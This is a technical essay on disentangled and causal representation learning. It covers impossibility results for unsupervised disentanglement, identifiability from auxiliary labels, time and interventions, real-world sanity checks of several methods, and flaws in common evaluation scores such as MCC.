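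Suppose some method finds perfectly disentangled codes for one account of how the pictures arose. Another account, with entangled factors, produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. The pictures are the method's only input, so it cannot determine which account is true, and its codes are entangled according to at least one of them.

The theorem applies to arbitrary mixing functions and distributions, but the real world may have structure that a learner can exploit, as Locatello and colleagues acknowledge. To exploit it, the learner needs an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) that suits the data. The theorem rules out learning the factors without such a bias.

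### Why the β-VAE does not escape

The β-VAE is a variational autoencoder with a stronger penalty on its codes. Averaged over the observations, it maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The prior p(z) is again a set of independent Gaussians. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation*, split the average penalty into two parts:

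average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here I(x; z) measures how much information the codes carry about the observation, and q(z) is the distribution of the codes over the whole data set. A larger β therefore pushes the network to keep less information and to make q(z) look more like independent Gaussians.

Neither pressure rules out a rotation. Rotating the codes preserves their information, so the first part of the penalty stays the same. The second part also stays the same, because the prior is identical in every direction. The decoder can undo the rotation, so the reconstruction is unchanged. Ben's codes would therefore score exactly as well as Anna's, whatever the value of β. Two related methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, add a penalty on the statistical dependence between codes, but this is zero for both Anna and Ben.

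In practice, the usual networks are more likely to settle on some angles than others. Träuble and colleagues cite a proof that variational autoencoders tend to align their codes with the directions along which the data vary most, as principal component analysis does. This happens because the noise in the codes is assumed, for convenience, to be uncorrelated. If changes in size alter the pictures much more than changes in brightness, the alignment could happen to separate the two, but the directions of greatest variation need not match the factors.

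### A test with 12,000 models

Experiments can test how much such accidental preferences help. In a 2018 study, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven data sets of simple images such as geometric shapes, cars and toy figures. They tried each method at six penalty strengths and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which set the chance elements of training, such as a network's starting weights. They knew the true factors, so they could measure how well each model had separated them. For one of their six measures, they held a factor fixed across a batch of images and tested how well a simple classifier could identify that factor from the codes.

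The choice of method explained, on average, only 37 per cent of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. A lucky run with poor settings often beat an unlucky run with good ones.

Some models scored well, but there was no reliable way to find them without labels. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels were not consistently related to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings on one labelled data set and using them on another. These settings did at least as well as randomly chosen ones in 59 per cent of trials, and in 55 per cent when the measure of disentanglement also changed. In 2020 they extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight data sets, and reached the same conclusion.

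The experiment used small networks trained on artificial images, and we can learn little from it about biases that nobody had built into the networks. It does show that a method's good average score would not have helped an agent much, because the agent has to rely on a single run and cannot check the result against the true factors.

### When the factors are correlated

In the cases so far, the true factors have been independent, which best suits methods that reward independent codes. Causal relations normally make factors dependent, as when rain wets a path or age affects both height and foot length.

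Rewarding independence can then lead to the wrong codes. In the garden example, rain and wetness are correlated, but rain and surprise (a path that is wet after a dry night or dry after a rainy one) are independent. A method that rewards independent codes would therefore score rain and surprise higher than rain and wetness, although surprise mixes rain and wetness.

Surprise is the noise term in the path's mechanism. Hyvärinen and colleagues show the general pattern for linear structural causal models. If the variables satisfy S = BS + N, where B contains the strengths of the arrows, then S = (I − B)⁻¹N, which is an ICA model whose independent components are the noise terms. Someone who observes S directly can work out the arrows from the noise terms, provided the noise is not Gaussian and the arrows form no loops. An agent that has only pixels cannot do this as easily, because it does not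 know which part of the mapping from noise to pixels comes from the mechanisms and which part comes from the mixing function.

Träuble and colleagues proved that an independent prior favours entangled codes when factors are correlated. They also trained 4,260 models to test the effect in practice. In one data set of simple three-dimensional scenes, they linked object size to viewing angle, so that large objects mostly appeared at large angles. They measured how hard it was to separate these two factors in the codes, compared with other pairs of factors. A higher score means more entanglement, and a smaller σ means a tighter link between size and angle.

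| Link between size and angle | Size and angle | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium (σ = 0.4) | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weak (σ = 0.7) | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When the links were strong, two codes typically shared the factors. One followed the main trend, from small objects at small angles to large objects at large angles, and the other measured departures from that trend, much like Ben's sum and difference. The effect was weaker in two other data sets, where the linked pair scored 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16 with the strongest link.

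The entangled codes were still useful. The model that Träuble and colleagues examined most closely could reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination absent from its training data. Its codes for these new scenes extended the grid formed by the codes for familiar ones. A hundred labelled examples were then enough to untangle much of the mixture, lowering the score for the strongest link from 0.38 to 0.17. The network had evidently learned most of what it needed to tell size from angle, even though no single code represented either.

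### What restores identifiability without action

An agent can recover the factors by watching if it has richer data or makes stronger assumptions. Researchers have found several sufficient conditions, and under each one the agent can detect a rotation.

One is an auxiliary label, such as the country or the hospital that an observation comes from. The label need not name any factor, but the distributions of the factors must change with it. Suppose that size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1 among the balls in one factory, and that these figures are reversed in a second factory. Size and brightness are independent in both. Ben's codes have a correlation of 0.6 in the first factory and −0.6 in the second. The two correlations cancel out in the pooled data, but an agent that knows which factory each ball came from can see that Ben's codes are not independent.

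The same idea works for nonlinear mixing. To sketch a proof, Hyvärinen and colleagues take the logarithm of the data's density for each value of the label and subtract one of these logarithms from the others. The terms that describe how the mixing function stretches space are the same for every label, so they cancel. With enough different labels, what remains is a linear mixture of functions of the single factors, which ordinary ICA can separate. The agent may still recover only a function of each factor, which in the simplest models is its square. The square of a ball's position doesn't distinguish left from right, so recovering it would fall short of full disentanglement.

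Time can serve as the label. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (2016), Hyvärinen and Morioka divided a time series into segments in which the factors have different distributions, and gave the first rigorous and general identifiability result for nonlinear ICA. The order of observations also helps within a segment. If a ball's size changes slowly and its brightness flickers, Ben's present value of z1 will be correlated with his previous value of z2, while size and brightness remain independent across any delay. This clue disappears if both factors are Gaussian and change at the same pace, so the theorems on time structure include conditions that exclude such cases.

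The sparsity assumption is that the mixing function makes each part of an observation depend on only a few factors. Moran and Aragam describe a version in which every factor has "anchor features" that depend on it alone. If the codes were rotated, an anchor feature would depend on several of them, so the agent can reject the rotated codes as not sparse enough. The assumption is plausible for gene activity, where a biological process may affect some genes that no other process affects. It is less plausible for pictures of moving objects, where almost any pixel can depend on almost any object.

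Paired views are observations, such as neighbouring frames in a video of a robot arm, that share the values of some factors. If only the brightness differs within a pair, both of Ben's codes change but one of Anna's stays fixed, so searching for codes that stay fixed removes the rotation. When Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs that differed in a single factor, the models often got perfect disentanglement scores, even when the factors were strongly correlated. But something has to change one factor and leave the others alone, and an agent's own interventions are an obvious way to do that.

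The theorems based on labels and time generally require the factors to be independent, either once the label is known or at all times. This limits their use for causal learning, because an arrow from rain to wetness would violate the requirement. Even an agent that recovers rain and wetness has achieved only weak disentanglement. Moran and Aragam distinguish the identifiability of the factors from that of the causal graph and stress that neither implies the other.

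### What this means for the disentanglement hypothesis

The impossibility results show that an agent can't find separate factors just by explaining unordered, unlabelled observations with independent codes. Animals are rarely so limited, because their observations arrive in order and they can often view the same object from several sides. Evolution may also have given them useful biases. Someone who thinks causal learning requires disentanglement can therefore accept these results and hold that agents find the factors in another way.

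Ben predicts every picture as well as Anna does, so an agent does not need separate factors to predict passive observations. But the hypothesis is about causes, and the theorem does not show whether Ben could learn what would happen if somebody changed only the brightness of a ball. The mere existence of entangled codes that fit the data therefore does not count against the hypothesis.

The theorem also does not cover what a more active agent could find out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that what an investigator can identify depends on the interactions available. Their example is two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but only one is magnetised, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart.

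## What does acting on the world add?

An agent that acts knows when it has done something and can see what changed. Anna and Ben, from the earlier example, predict every picture of a ball equally well, but Anna's codes are size and brightness, while Ben's are two mixtures of them. If they turn a dimmer switch that affects only the ball's brightness, this changes one of Anna's codes and both of Ben's.

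This favours Anna only if a single action should change a single code, which is an assumption about how actions relate to factors. Much of the research on learning by acting consists of proofs of what follows from different versions of this assumption.

### Factors the agent can control

Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, turned the assumption into a training objective, building on a paper from 2017. Their agent learns its codes together with a set of policies, which are rules for choosing actions. In the simplest version every code has its own policy, whose job is to change that code and leave the others alone. Nobody rewards the agent for reaching a goal. Its only reward is a quantity called selectivity:

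selectivity of policy k = E[log(A_k / average of A_j over all factors j)]

Here A_j measures how well the change in the codes from before the policy runs to after it ends matches factor j. In one version, A_j is the distance the codes moved in the direction assigned to factor j, and movement in the opposite direction counts as zero. Selectivity is high when the change matches the policy's own factor much better than it matches the average factor.

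Suppose there are four such directions, up and down for each of two codes, and a policy makes the ball brighter by one unit. Anna's codes move by 0 and 1. One direction scores 1 and the other three score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the selectivity is log 4, or 1.39. Ben's codes move by −0.71 and 0.71. Two directions score 0.71 each and the other two score 0, so the average is 0.35 and the selectivity is log 2, or 0.69. Training on this reward would push Ben's codes towards Anna's.

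Thomas and colleagues show that selectivity is a lower bound on how much the outcome reveals about which policy the agent followed. Ben's codes reveal this as well as Anna's do, since they contain the same information. The push arises because the score measures changes in one code at a time. Whether a factor is independently controllable depends on the agent's available policies as well as on the world. If those policies made the ball larger and brighter by equal amounts, or larger and dimmer by equal amounts, each would change only one of Ben's codes, and he would score 1.39 too.

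Thomas and colleagues tested the version with one policy per code on a grid that contained two handwritten digits. Eight actions moved either digit up, down, left or right. The encoder received raw pixels and trained only on selectivity, not on reconstructing the image. Each of the four coordinates came to have at least one code that followed it almost linearly. In a small maze, where the system also learned to reconstruct images, they gave the agent a duplicate "up" action and a diagonal one. The system assigned both "up" actions to one factor and formed no distinct factor for the diagonal move, which "down" and "left" already explain. The results are clean, but both environments were very small, and Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm unstable and report that it often settled on fewer factors than they wanted.

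Some causes are beyond any agent's control. No policy can make it rain, so an agent in a garden would get no reward for having a separate code for rain, even if rain strongly affects the plants. A reconstruction objective would make the codes keep information about rain, but not separate it from other information. The method relies on the hypothesis that an agent can control most factors independently. This may be true in a maze, but it is much less plausible for the weather or the behaviour of other animals.

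A subtler difficulty arises when one factor causes another. For example, a lamp with an adjustable stem might stand on a table of adjustable height, so that raising the table also raises the lamp. If the agent has one code for the table's height and one for the lamp's height, raising the table changes both, and the selectivity is only 0.69. If it has codes for the table's height and the stem's length, raising the table changes only the first, and the selectivity is the full 1.39. The objective therefore favours the second pair. Stem length is a good variable, but neither variable in this pair causes the other, so the agent has no causal relation between them to learn.

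### Symmetries and transitions

In 2018 Higgins and colleagues proposed a definition of disentanglement that includes the effects of actions. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019), argue that no agent can satisfy this definition by learning from still pictures alone.

A symmetry, in this sense, is a reversible transformation of the world that leaves some aspect of it unchanged, as moving an object upwards leaves its horizontal position unchanged. The symmetries form a group G, which means roughly that one can combine them and undo them. The definition assumes that G splits into separate parts, G = G_1 × … × G_n, such as horizontal moves, vertical moves and changes of colour. Let f be the function from states of the world to codes. The representation is disentangled with respect to this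 split if it meets two conditions:

- Every symmetry g has a matching operation on the codes, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every state w.
- The codes divide into parts Z_1, …, Z_n, and the symmetries in G_i change only Z_i.

Under the first condition, the agent gets the same result whether it moves the object and encodes the new picture, or encodes the old picture and applies the operation to the codes. Its codes therefore come with a small world model, an internal model of how the environment changes when the agent acts. Some actions, such as eating a piece of food, are not symmetries because the agent can't undo them.

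An agent cannot learn from still pictures alone how its actions change what it sees. For example, suppose an agent can step its own colour through a cycle, which runs red, green, blue in one world and red, blue, green in another. The two worlds have the same states and can produce exactly the same pictures. But a step from red leads to green in one and to blue in the other, so any rule for how a step changes the codes is wrong in at least one of them. The proof by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues generalises this by reordering the values of the factors. Their formula overcounts the rival worlds, because some reorderings give the same cycle, but the proof needs only one rival. To tell the worlds apart, the agent needs transitions, each consisting of an observation, an action and the next observation.

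How much this proves depends on the definition of "disentangled". A code for colour can be modular and informative in both worlds without any transitions. Still pictures lack only the effects of actions, which Higgins and colleagues had included in their definition. The proof also doesn't require the learner itself to act, because a spectator with a record of somebody else's actions would have the same transitions.

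The experiments support this. A disc moves up, down, left and right on a plane, and reappears at the opposite edge when it leaves. A variational autoencoder trained on still images learned codes that matched the disc's two coordinates up to scale. It did not represent the effects of the moves, so a second network learned them from transitions, including the jump from edge to edge.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues then looked for codes on which every action is a linear operation, which might make later learning easier. Two codes, one for each coordinate, are not enough. If N steps to the right bring the disc back to where it began, and each step multiplies the horizontal code by the same number a, then a^N = 1. So a is 1 or −1, and the code can take at most two values. Repeated rotation in a plane can bring a point back to its start after any number of steps, so each coordinate needs two codes,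 the sine and cosine of an angle, and the disc's position needs four.

An autoencoder trained on still images used only two of its four codes. Another, trained on transitions and penalized for wrongly predicting the next codes, learned the required rotations almost exactly. However, its designers had fixed in advance which pair of codes a horizontal move could affect, so the network had to learn how each action changes the codes but not which codes it changes.

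### The lamp and the table

Causal theorems use a different assumption about actions, namely that each one changes a single mechanism. The difference matters whenever one factor affects another, as the table affects the lamp. Measure both heights as departures from their averages, and let

- S_1 = N_1 be the height of the table,
- S_2 = S_1 + N_2 be the height of the lamp.

The noise term N_2 is the length of the stem. Let N_1 and N_2 be independent and Gaussian, each with a variance of 1. The agent has two sensors, and each gives a weighted sum of the two heights, so X = AS, with weights in A that the agent does not know. The joint density p of the heights satisfies

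−2 log p(S_1, S_2) = S_1² + (S_2 − S_1)² + constant

Now somebody starts to vary the table's height more widely, so that N_1 has a variance of 4. The first term shrinks to S_1²/4, and the expression changes by 0.75 S_1², apart from a constant. The agent can compute this change from its sensor readings without knowing A, because A stretches the space equally in both data sets and so cancels out. The result is the square of one weighted sum of the readings, and that sum is the table's height, up to scale and sign.

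Next, somebody returns the table to normal and varies the stem instead, so that N_2 has a variance of 4. The same calculation gives a change of 0.75 (S_2 − S_1)², so the agent has found the length of the stem, not the height of the lamp. Its two codes, S_1 and S_2 − S_1, are independent in all three data sets, which is consistent with the two variables behind the readings being causally unrelated. Selectivity favours the same pair of codes. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) give the general reason. If an intervention may replace a factor's noise and leave the rest of its mechanism intact, a model made of the noise terms should fit as well as the true one.

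The agent can find the lamp's height only if somebody breaks the link between the lamp and the table. Suppose the lamp now hangs from the ceiling, at a height that varies independently of the table's. Researchers call this a hard intervention, even though the lamp's height still varies, because its direct cause no longer affects it. If the agent already has S_1, any second code has the form aS_2 + bS_1, where a is not zero. While the lamp hangs from the ceiling, the covariance of this code with the table's height is b. If the agent requires its codes to be independent in this data set, b must be 0, so the second code is the lamp's height, up to scale. An agent that started with the stem's length would find a covariance of −1 and correct it by adding S_1. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, use this correction as the last stage of their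 algorithm for linear mixing.

The agent can also work out which factor comes first. Moran and Aragam explain that intervening on a factor with no causes changes the expression by a multiple of a single square, or in matrix terms by a difference of rank one. When the lamp hangs from the ceiling with a variance of 1, however, the expression changes by (S_2 − S_1)² − S_2² = S_1² − 2S_1S_2, which is not a multiple of a single square. An algorithm can look for a rank-one difference, set that factor aside and repeat the search among the rest. The varying stem passes the same test, so the agent could mistake it for a factor with no causes.

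In an intermediate case, somebody puts the lamp on a spring that absorbs half of every rise, so that S_2 = 0.5S_1 + N_2. This changes the strength of the arrow, which lets the agent detect that the table affects the lamp. But S_2 plus almost any multiple of S_1 would fit the data as well as S_2 does. Varici and colleagues prove the general version for linear mixing. One soft intervention per factor reveals which factors lie upstream of which, and recovers each factor up to a mixture with those upstream of it. One hard intervention per factor recovers the whole graph, and every factor up to order and scale. Both results require a condition that excludes interventions like the varying stem, but the mechanisms need not be linear.

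### When the mixing is not linear

Cameras do not deliver weighted sums. For them, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove a theorem that lets the mixing function and the mechanisms take almost any form. It makes these assumptions:

1. The mixing function is smooth and invertible and stays the same throughout, and the agent knows how many factors there are.
2. For every factor there are two data sets, each collected under a different hard intervention on that factor alone. The agent knows which data sets belong together, but not which factor a pair concerns.
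3. The two interventions give the factor clearly different distributions. Formally, the ratio of their densities has a derivative that is nowhere zero.
4. All densities are smooth and positive everywhere, and the factors show no independence that the causal graph does not imply (a condition called faithfulness).

Any model that meets these assumptions and reproduces all the data then contains the true factors, though their order may differ and each may be rescaled separately. It also contains the true graph, with the factors relabelled to match.

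The heart of the proof is a cancellation. In the two data sets of a pair, every mechanism is the same except that of the target, say factor i. When the agent divides one density by the other, the shared mechanisms drop out, along with the stretching due to the mixing function:

p(x in data set 1) / p(x in data set 2) = q(s_i) / r(s_i)

Here q and r are the densities that the two interventions give the factor. The left side depends only on the observations, and the right side depends on only one factor. Suppose one intervention draws the table's height, s_1, from a normal distribution with mean 1 and the other from a normal distribution with mean 0, both with variance 1. The logarithm of the ratio is then s_1 − 0.5. The agent can therefore work out the table's height by comparing how common a picture is in the two data sets, however complicated the mapping from heights to pixels. A rival model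 must produce the same ratio from a single code of its own, so that code must be a function of the table's height alone.

The rescaling can be any smooth, invertible function. One agent might measure the table in centimetres and another on a scale whose steps shrink towards the top. The definition of disentanglement already permits this kind of relabelling. The agents could not find out which scale is right by intervening more, because von Kügelgen and colleagues show that every intervention on the true factors has an equally sparse counterpart on the rescaled ones that affects the observations in the same way. They also show that the strength of each causal influence, measured by how much the joint distribution would change if one removed the arrow, is the same on every scale.

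With two factors, one hard intervention on each is enough, given ordinary data and a condition that rules out coincidences between the mechanisms. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that this extends to more factors. The obstacle is that n factors allow n! − 1 wrong ways to match interventions to factors, which is 3,628,799 for ten factors. Varici and colleagues keep two hard interventions per factor but drop the faithfulness assumption, and their agent does not need to know which data sets form a pair. Their algorithm uses the score, which is the gradient of the log density. Two hard interventions on the same factor change the score only along that factor, so the algorithm looks for an encoder that confines such changes to as few codes as possible.

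### Using time and the agent's own commands

The theorems above compare whole data sets, each collected while one mechanism stayed altered. An agent's experience is more like a single stream, in which it presses one thing, watches, and presses another. CITRIS, which Lippe and colleagues introduced in 2022, and BISCUIT, which followed in 2023, learn from streams of this kind. In the basic model, a factor's next value depends on the present state of the world and on whether the agent is acting on that factor:

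P(next S | present S, I) = ∏ P(next S_i | present S, I_i)

The variable I_i is 1 if the agent acts on factor i at that moment and 0 otherwise. The order of events now determines the direction of the arrows, since the present can affect the next moment but not the reverse. Varici and colleagues list the 2022 method among those that assume no factor affects another within a single time step. The lamp on the table would break this assumption, because it rises in the same frame as the table. Later methods allow effects within a step if the data are diverse enough.

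According to Moran and Aragam, the 2022 method needs to know the interventions at each step, but the 2023 method does not if the interventions are binary, meaning that at any moment the agent either affects a factor or does not. This condition excludes Ben's codes. Suppose that touching one spot makes the ball larger by one unit and touching another makes it brighter by one unit. Each of Anna's codes has two mechanisms, one for when the agent touches the relevant spot and one for when it does not. Ben's first code, (s1 − s2)/√2, has three, because it can stay the same, rise by 0.71 or fall by 0.71, so a learner that allows only two mechanisms per code has to reject it.

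This suits an agent, which knows its own motor commands even when it does not know what they affect. It works only if different factors respond to different commands. If a single button made the ball larger and brighter by equal amounts, and the agent could not affect either in any other way, Ben's first code would never respond and his second would have two mechanisms. The learner would then have no grounds to reject his codes.

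### Recovering blocks of factors

An agent with only that button might still separate the ball's size and brightness, taken together, from everything else in the scene. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, define this as block-level identifiability. Divide the factors into blocks B_1, …, B_K. Recovery of the blocks means that

Z_{B_k} = Ψ_k(S_{B_π(k)}) for every k,

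where π reorders the blocks and each Ψ_k is an invertible function. The codes in one block depend only on the factors in one block, but within a block they may mix those factors in any way that loses no information. Li and colleagues call this weaker than the recovery of single factors and often more realistic. A push usually changes a cup's position and its orientation together, so a robot might learn one block for the cup and another for the kettle, without a separate code for how far the cup has turned. To learn that a cup under the tap fills with water, it could use the whole block.

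Researchers have also tried to require less of the interventions. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2025, revised 2026), Ng, Xie and colleagues allow interventions that are soft, affect several factors at once, and have targets the agent does not know. The mixing can be any smooth, invertible function, and they still recover the complete causal graph. However, they assume that each factor is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise, whose size may also depend on those causes, and that these functions are not all linear.

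They also need many data sets in which the mechanisms differ. The minimum is

3n + 3E + T − 2K + 1

where n is the number of factors and K the number of factors that affect nothing else. E and T count the links and triangles in the causal graph after one removes the arrowheads and joins any two factors that share an effect. A chain of three factors has two links, no triangles and one factor at the end, which makes 14 data sets. If two of the three factors are instead separate causes of the third, the total is 18.

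Even then, a code may mix its factor with what Ng and colleagues call surrounding parents, which are direct causes of the factor that also directly cause all of its effects. In a nonlinear version of the lamp example, the table counts as a surrounding parent because the lamp affects nothing else, so the lamp's code may also depend on the table's height. In a simulated chain of three factors, the first two codes each matched their own factor one to one, while the third code mixed the third factor with the second, as the theorem allows.

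### Could a real agent meet the conditions?

The requirement for an intervention on every factor is probably the hardest to meet, and it is unavoidable in linear models. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) prove in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* that if even one factor lacks an intervention, different models can produce the same data. An agent that only cranks the table learns the table's height, but its other code can be almost any mixture of the two heights. The failure to separate factors may therefore be limited to those without an intervention.

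The agent doesn't have to make every intervention itself. A gust of wind, a change of season or another animal can alter a mechanism, and the theorems apply as long as the agent can tell which observations come from which conditions. Several interventions can also target the same factor without the agent knowing which ones do. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) covers this case when each factor has at least one intervention.

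An action can affect many things and still satisfy the assumption that each action changes one mechanism. Cranking the table moves the table, the lamp and the lamp's shadow, but the assumption holds because the table's movement causes the other changes. It fails when an action directly changes several mechanisms, as when opening a window alters the temperature, noise and smell of a room.

A failure of this kind can be hard to notice. Suppose a lever raises the table and shortens the lamp's stem by the same amount, so that the lamp stays at the same height. Even if the agent can read both heights directly, it will get the direction of causation wrong if it assumes that the lever changes only one mechanism. Under that assumption, the data fit a model in which the lamp's height affects the table's and don't fit the true model, so the agent sees no sign of a mistake. To avoid such actions, it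 would already have to know something about the mechanisms.

Hard interventions are easier to achieve. When an agent grips the lamp and holds it in the air, the lamp's position no longer depends on the table. But the agent's own body can prevent a hard intervention. Varici and colleagues give the example of a robot arm seen by a camera, with the joint angles as the factors. The angles that one joint can reach may depend on the angles of the others, so even a direct command to that joint can amount to a soft intervention.

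The theorems also treat an intervention as a lasting condition under which the factor takes random values over its whole range. To reproduce the lamp example, an agent would have to hang the lamp at many heights, chosen without regard to the table, while the table varied on its own. If it hung the lamp higher whenever the table was high, the two would remain correlated, and the calculation that isolates the lamp's height would give the wrong answer. This requirement is restrictive because agents normally act in response to what they observe, though methods that condition on the present state can account for some of that dependence.

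Ng and colleagues prove that, when each intervention affects one factor, knowing which interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets, up to the names of the factors. An agent could try to make two interventions share a target by running one motor command at two strengths, much as von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that an experimenter might keep the set-up and vary its settings. But the agent would, in effect, have to know already that the command acts on the same factor at both strengths.

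The theorems also assume that the agent knows the number of factors and that every observation determines all of them. These two assumptions are in tension. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that one can always remove a confounder by counting it as another factor, but that this can make the system very large, which makes a single observation less likely to determine every factor. Two boxes that look the same but differ in weight violate the second assumption. An agent would naturally lift them to tell them apart, but the theorems don't cover this use of action, because they treat an action as changing the factors and never as helping the agent observe them better. They also don't cover using the magnet to distinguish two iron filings.

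Finally, the guarantees assume unlimited data and a perfect search. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tried a method that has to compare every candidate graph and every assignment of targets. They say this becomes intractable even for a moderate number of factors, and their main simulations had two factors. Moran and Aragam add that researchers know little about how much data such methods need, or how they behave when an assumption is slightly wrong.

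### Acting before separating

In the interventional theorems, the agent starts without separate codes for the factors and uses data in which one mechanism has changed to find both the codes and the graph. It can therefore see one factor vary alone before it represents the factors separately, which the argument for the disentanglement hypothesis assumed was impossible. The agent's actions do need to be selective, but whether they are depends more on its body and surroundings than on its representation.

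A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the agent still ends up with separate codes, and that its causal model arrives along with them. But some causal predictions do not need the codes even then. Suppose an agent has learned the density of its raw observations in three conditions: ordinary ones (p_0), an intervention on one factor (p_1) and an intervention on another (p_2). It has never seen both interventions at once. Each of them replaces one term in the product of mechanisms, so the density under both together is

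p_12(x) = p_1(x) p_2(x) / p_0(x)

The effect of the mixing function cancels here too. Varici and colleagues derive a similar result using scores, and note that it lets an agent extrapolate to new combinations of interventions without recovering any factors. In the lamp example, an agent that had seen the table's height vary widely, and had separately seen the lamp hang from the ceiling, could predict its sensor readings for both at once without knowing either height. The formula works only for combinations of interventions that the agent has already seen one at a time, and it does not identify what the agent is acting on.

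## Do the methods find causal variables in practice, and do disentangled codes help?

The theorems about learning from interventions assume unlimited data and a perfect search, so they do not show how well a method would work on pictures from a real camera. Experiments have rarely shown this either, because researchers mostly test a new method on artificial data they generate to fit its assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical apparatus so simple that any general-purpose method should succeed on it.

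### Three methods and a tunnel of light

The apparatus is a tunnel with red, green and blue lights at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters that dim the light on its way to the camera. The five factors are the brightness of each light and the angle of each filter. Gamella and colleagues set these values using a structural causal model they designed, so they knew the true factors and graph.

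The mixing function is simple too. Short of overexposure, a pixel's brightness is roughly proportional to the brightness of the lights. The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ_1 − θ_2) + β_0

where θ_1 and θ_2 are their angles and β_0 accounts for the light that gets through even when the filters are at right angles. This expression depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filters' frames form a halo around the picture that reveals each angle. An ordinary network trained on labelled pictures could read off all five factors, so the pictures do contain the information.

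Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. They ran each method on the real data and on the output of a simulator that turned the same settings into noiseless pictures and sensor readings. A method that fails only on the real data probably has trouble with the real mixing function, while one that fails on both has some other problem as well.

The first method, contrastive causal representation learning, compares ordinary data with data from an intervention on each factor. It received 60,000 pictures, 10,000 from each of six conditions. On the simulated pictures, its codes had an average correlation of 0.89 with the factors, and its graph had two errors. On the real pictures, the correlation was 0.29, the graph had 7.6 errors on average, and five runs of the same program produced very different graphs. The method assumes that the same factors always produce the same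 picture, but in the tunnel the lights flicker 2,000 times a second, the sensors add noise, and the filter angles affect how much the noise matters. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method failed to detect the interventions in its codes, a delicate statistical task that noise makes harder.

The second method looks for factors that two kinds of observation share. Given the camera pictures and readings that depend only on the lights, it recovered the three colours. Given the pictures and a sensor reading of one filter's angle, it should have recovered that angle but did not, although the reading is almost a copy of it. The sensor network learned to pass the reading on, but the picture network never extracted the angle, even though a network of the same design could do so with labels. The results on simulated data were much the same, so noise did not cause the failure.

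The third was CITRIS, the 2022 method that learns from a stream of observations and is given the factor that each intervention targets. The code assigned to a factor explained, on average, only 9 per cent of that factor's variation in the real data and 12 per cent in the simulated data, while a code meant for something else explained over 60 per cent in both datasets. Gamella and colleagues could not find where CITRIS failed, though they suspect that a weakness in one of its many parts, such as the encoder, affected the rest. They had also left out a step from the original experiments that an agent could not perform, in which the true factors are used to choose the best of several trained models.

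Gamella and colleagues tested only three methods, chosen partly because working code existed. They searched widely for good settings for each method and first checked each program on data like those in the original papers. Their apparatus tests only the assumptions about the mixing function, because the causal relations among the apparatus's settings were artificial. Still, two of the three methods failed on noiseless pictures of a very simple scene. For those two, the problem seems to be turning a theorem into a training procedure that works, which more general theorems would not fix.

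### How the scores can mislead

These conclusions depend on the scores, and Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, show that the usual ones can be badly wrong. They examined three in detail:

- **MCC**, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with a single code and averages the strengths of the correlations. Gamella and colleagues used it for the contrastive method.
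- **R²** measures how much of the factors' variation a simple rule, usually a linear one, can predict from all the codes together.
- **DCI-D** trains a predictor for each factor and checks whether each code matters to only one of them.

Joshi and colleagues built the codes by hand instead of training a network, so they knew what each score should be. R² has the most obvious limitation, since a high score shows that a linear rule can recover the factors from the codes, but not that each factor has its own code. Ben, for example, would get a perfect R² even though his two codes are rotated mixtures of a ball's size and brightness, because a linear rule can undo the rotation.

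MCC is meant to detect such mixtures, but it can be high despite them when the factors are correlated. Suppose one code is three times the size plus twice the brightness, and the other is twice the size plus three times the brightness. If size and brightness are independent and equally variable, the MCC is 0.83. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.98, although the codes mix the factors just as before. In Joshi and colleagues' simulations, correlation raised the MCC of entangled codes to as much as 0.97. DCI-D, by contrast, can be too low. It can drop close to zero for codes that mix the factors but lose no information, which makes them hard to tell from useless ones.

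MCC can also be high when factors are missing. It includes only matched pairs, so an encoder that recovers one factor out of ten and discards the rest gets a perfect score. R² would be about 0.1, which seems fairer, but an omission does not always deserve a penalty. In an electric circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so an encoder that leaves out voltage may lose no information. None of the scores accounted for this kind of redundancy, where one factor depends on two others.

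Other errors arise when there are more codes than factors. If an encoder spreads each factor over several codes, as with the sine and cosine of an angle, no single code matches the factor well. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to about 0.65 with ten, although each group of codes still determined its factor. For linear mixtures, DCI-D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the codes remained entangled.

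Codes of pure noise scored 0.83 on MCC when there were half as many codes as samples. MCC matches each factor with the code that correlates best with it, and with so many codes relative to samples, some correlate well by chance. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting MCC when the number of codes exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A test with 64 codes and 500 labelled samples is over that limit.

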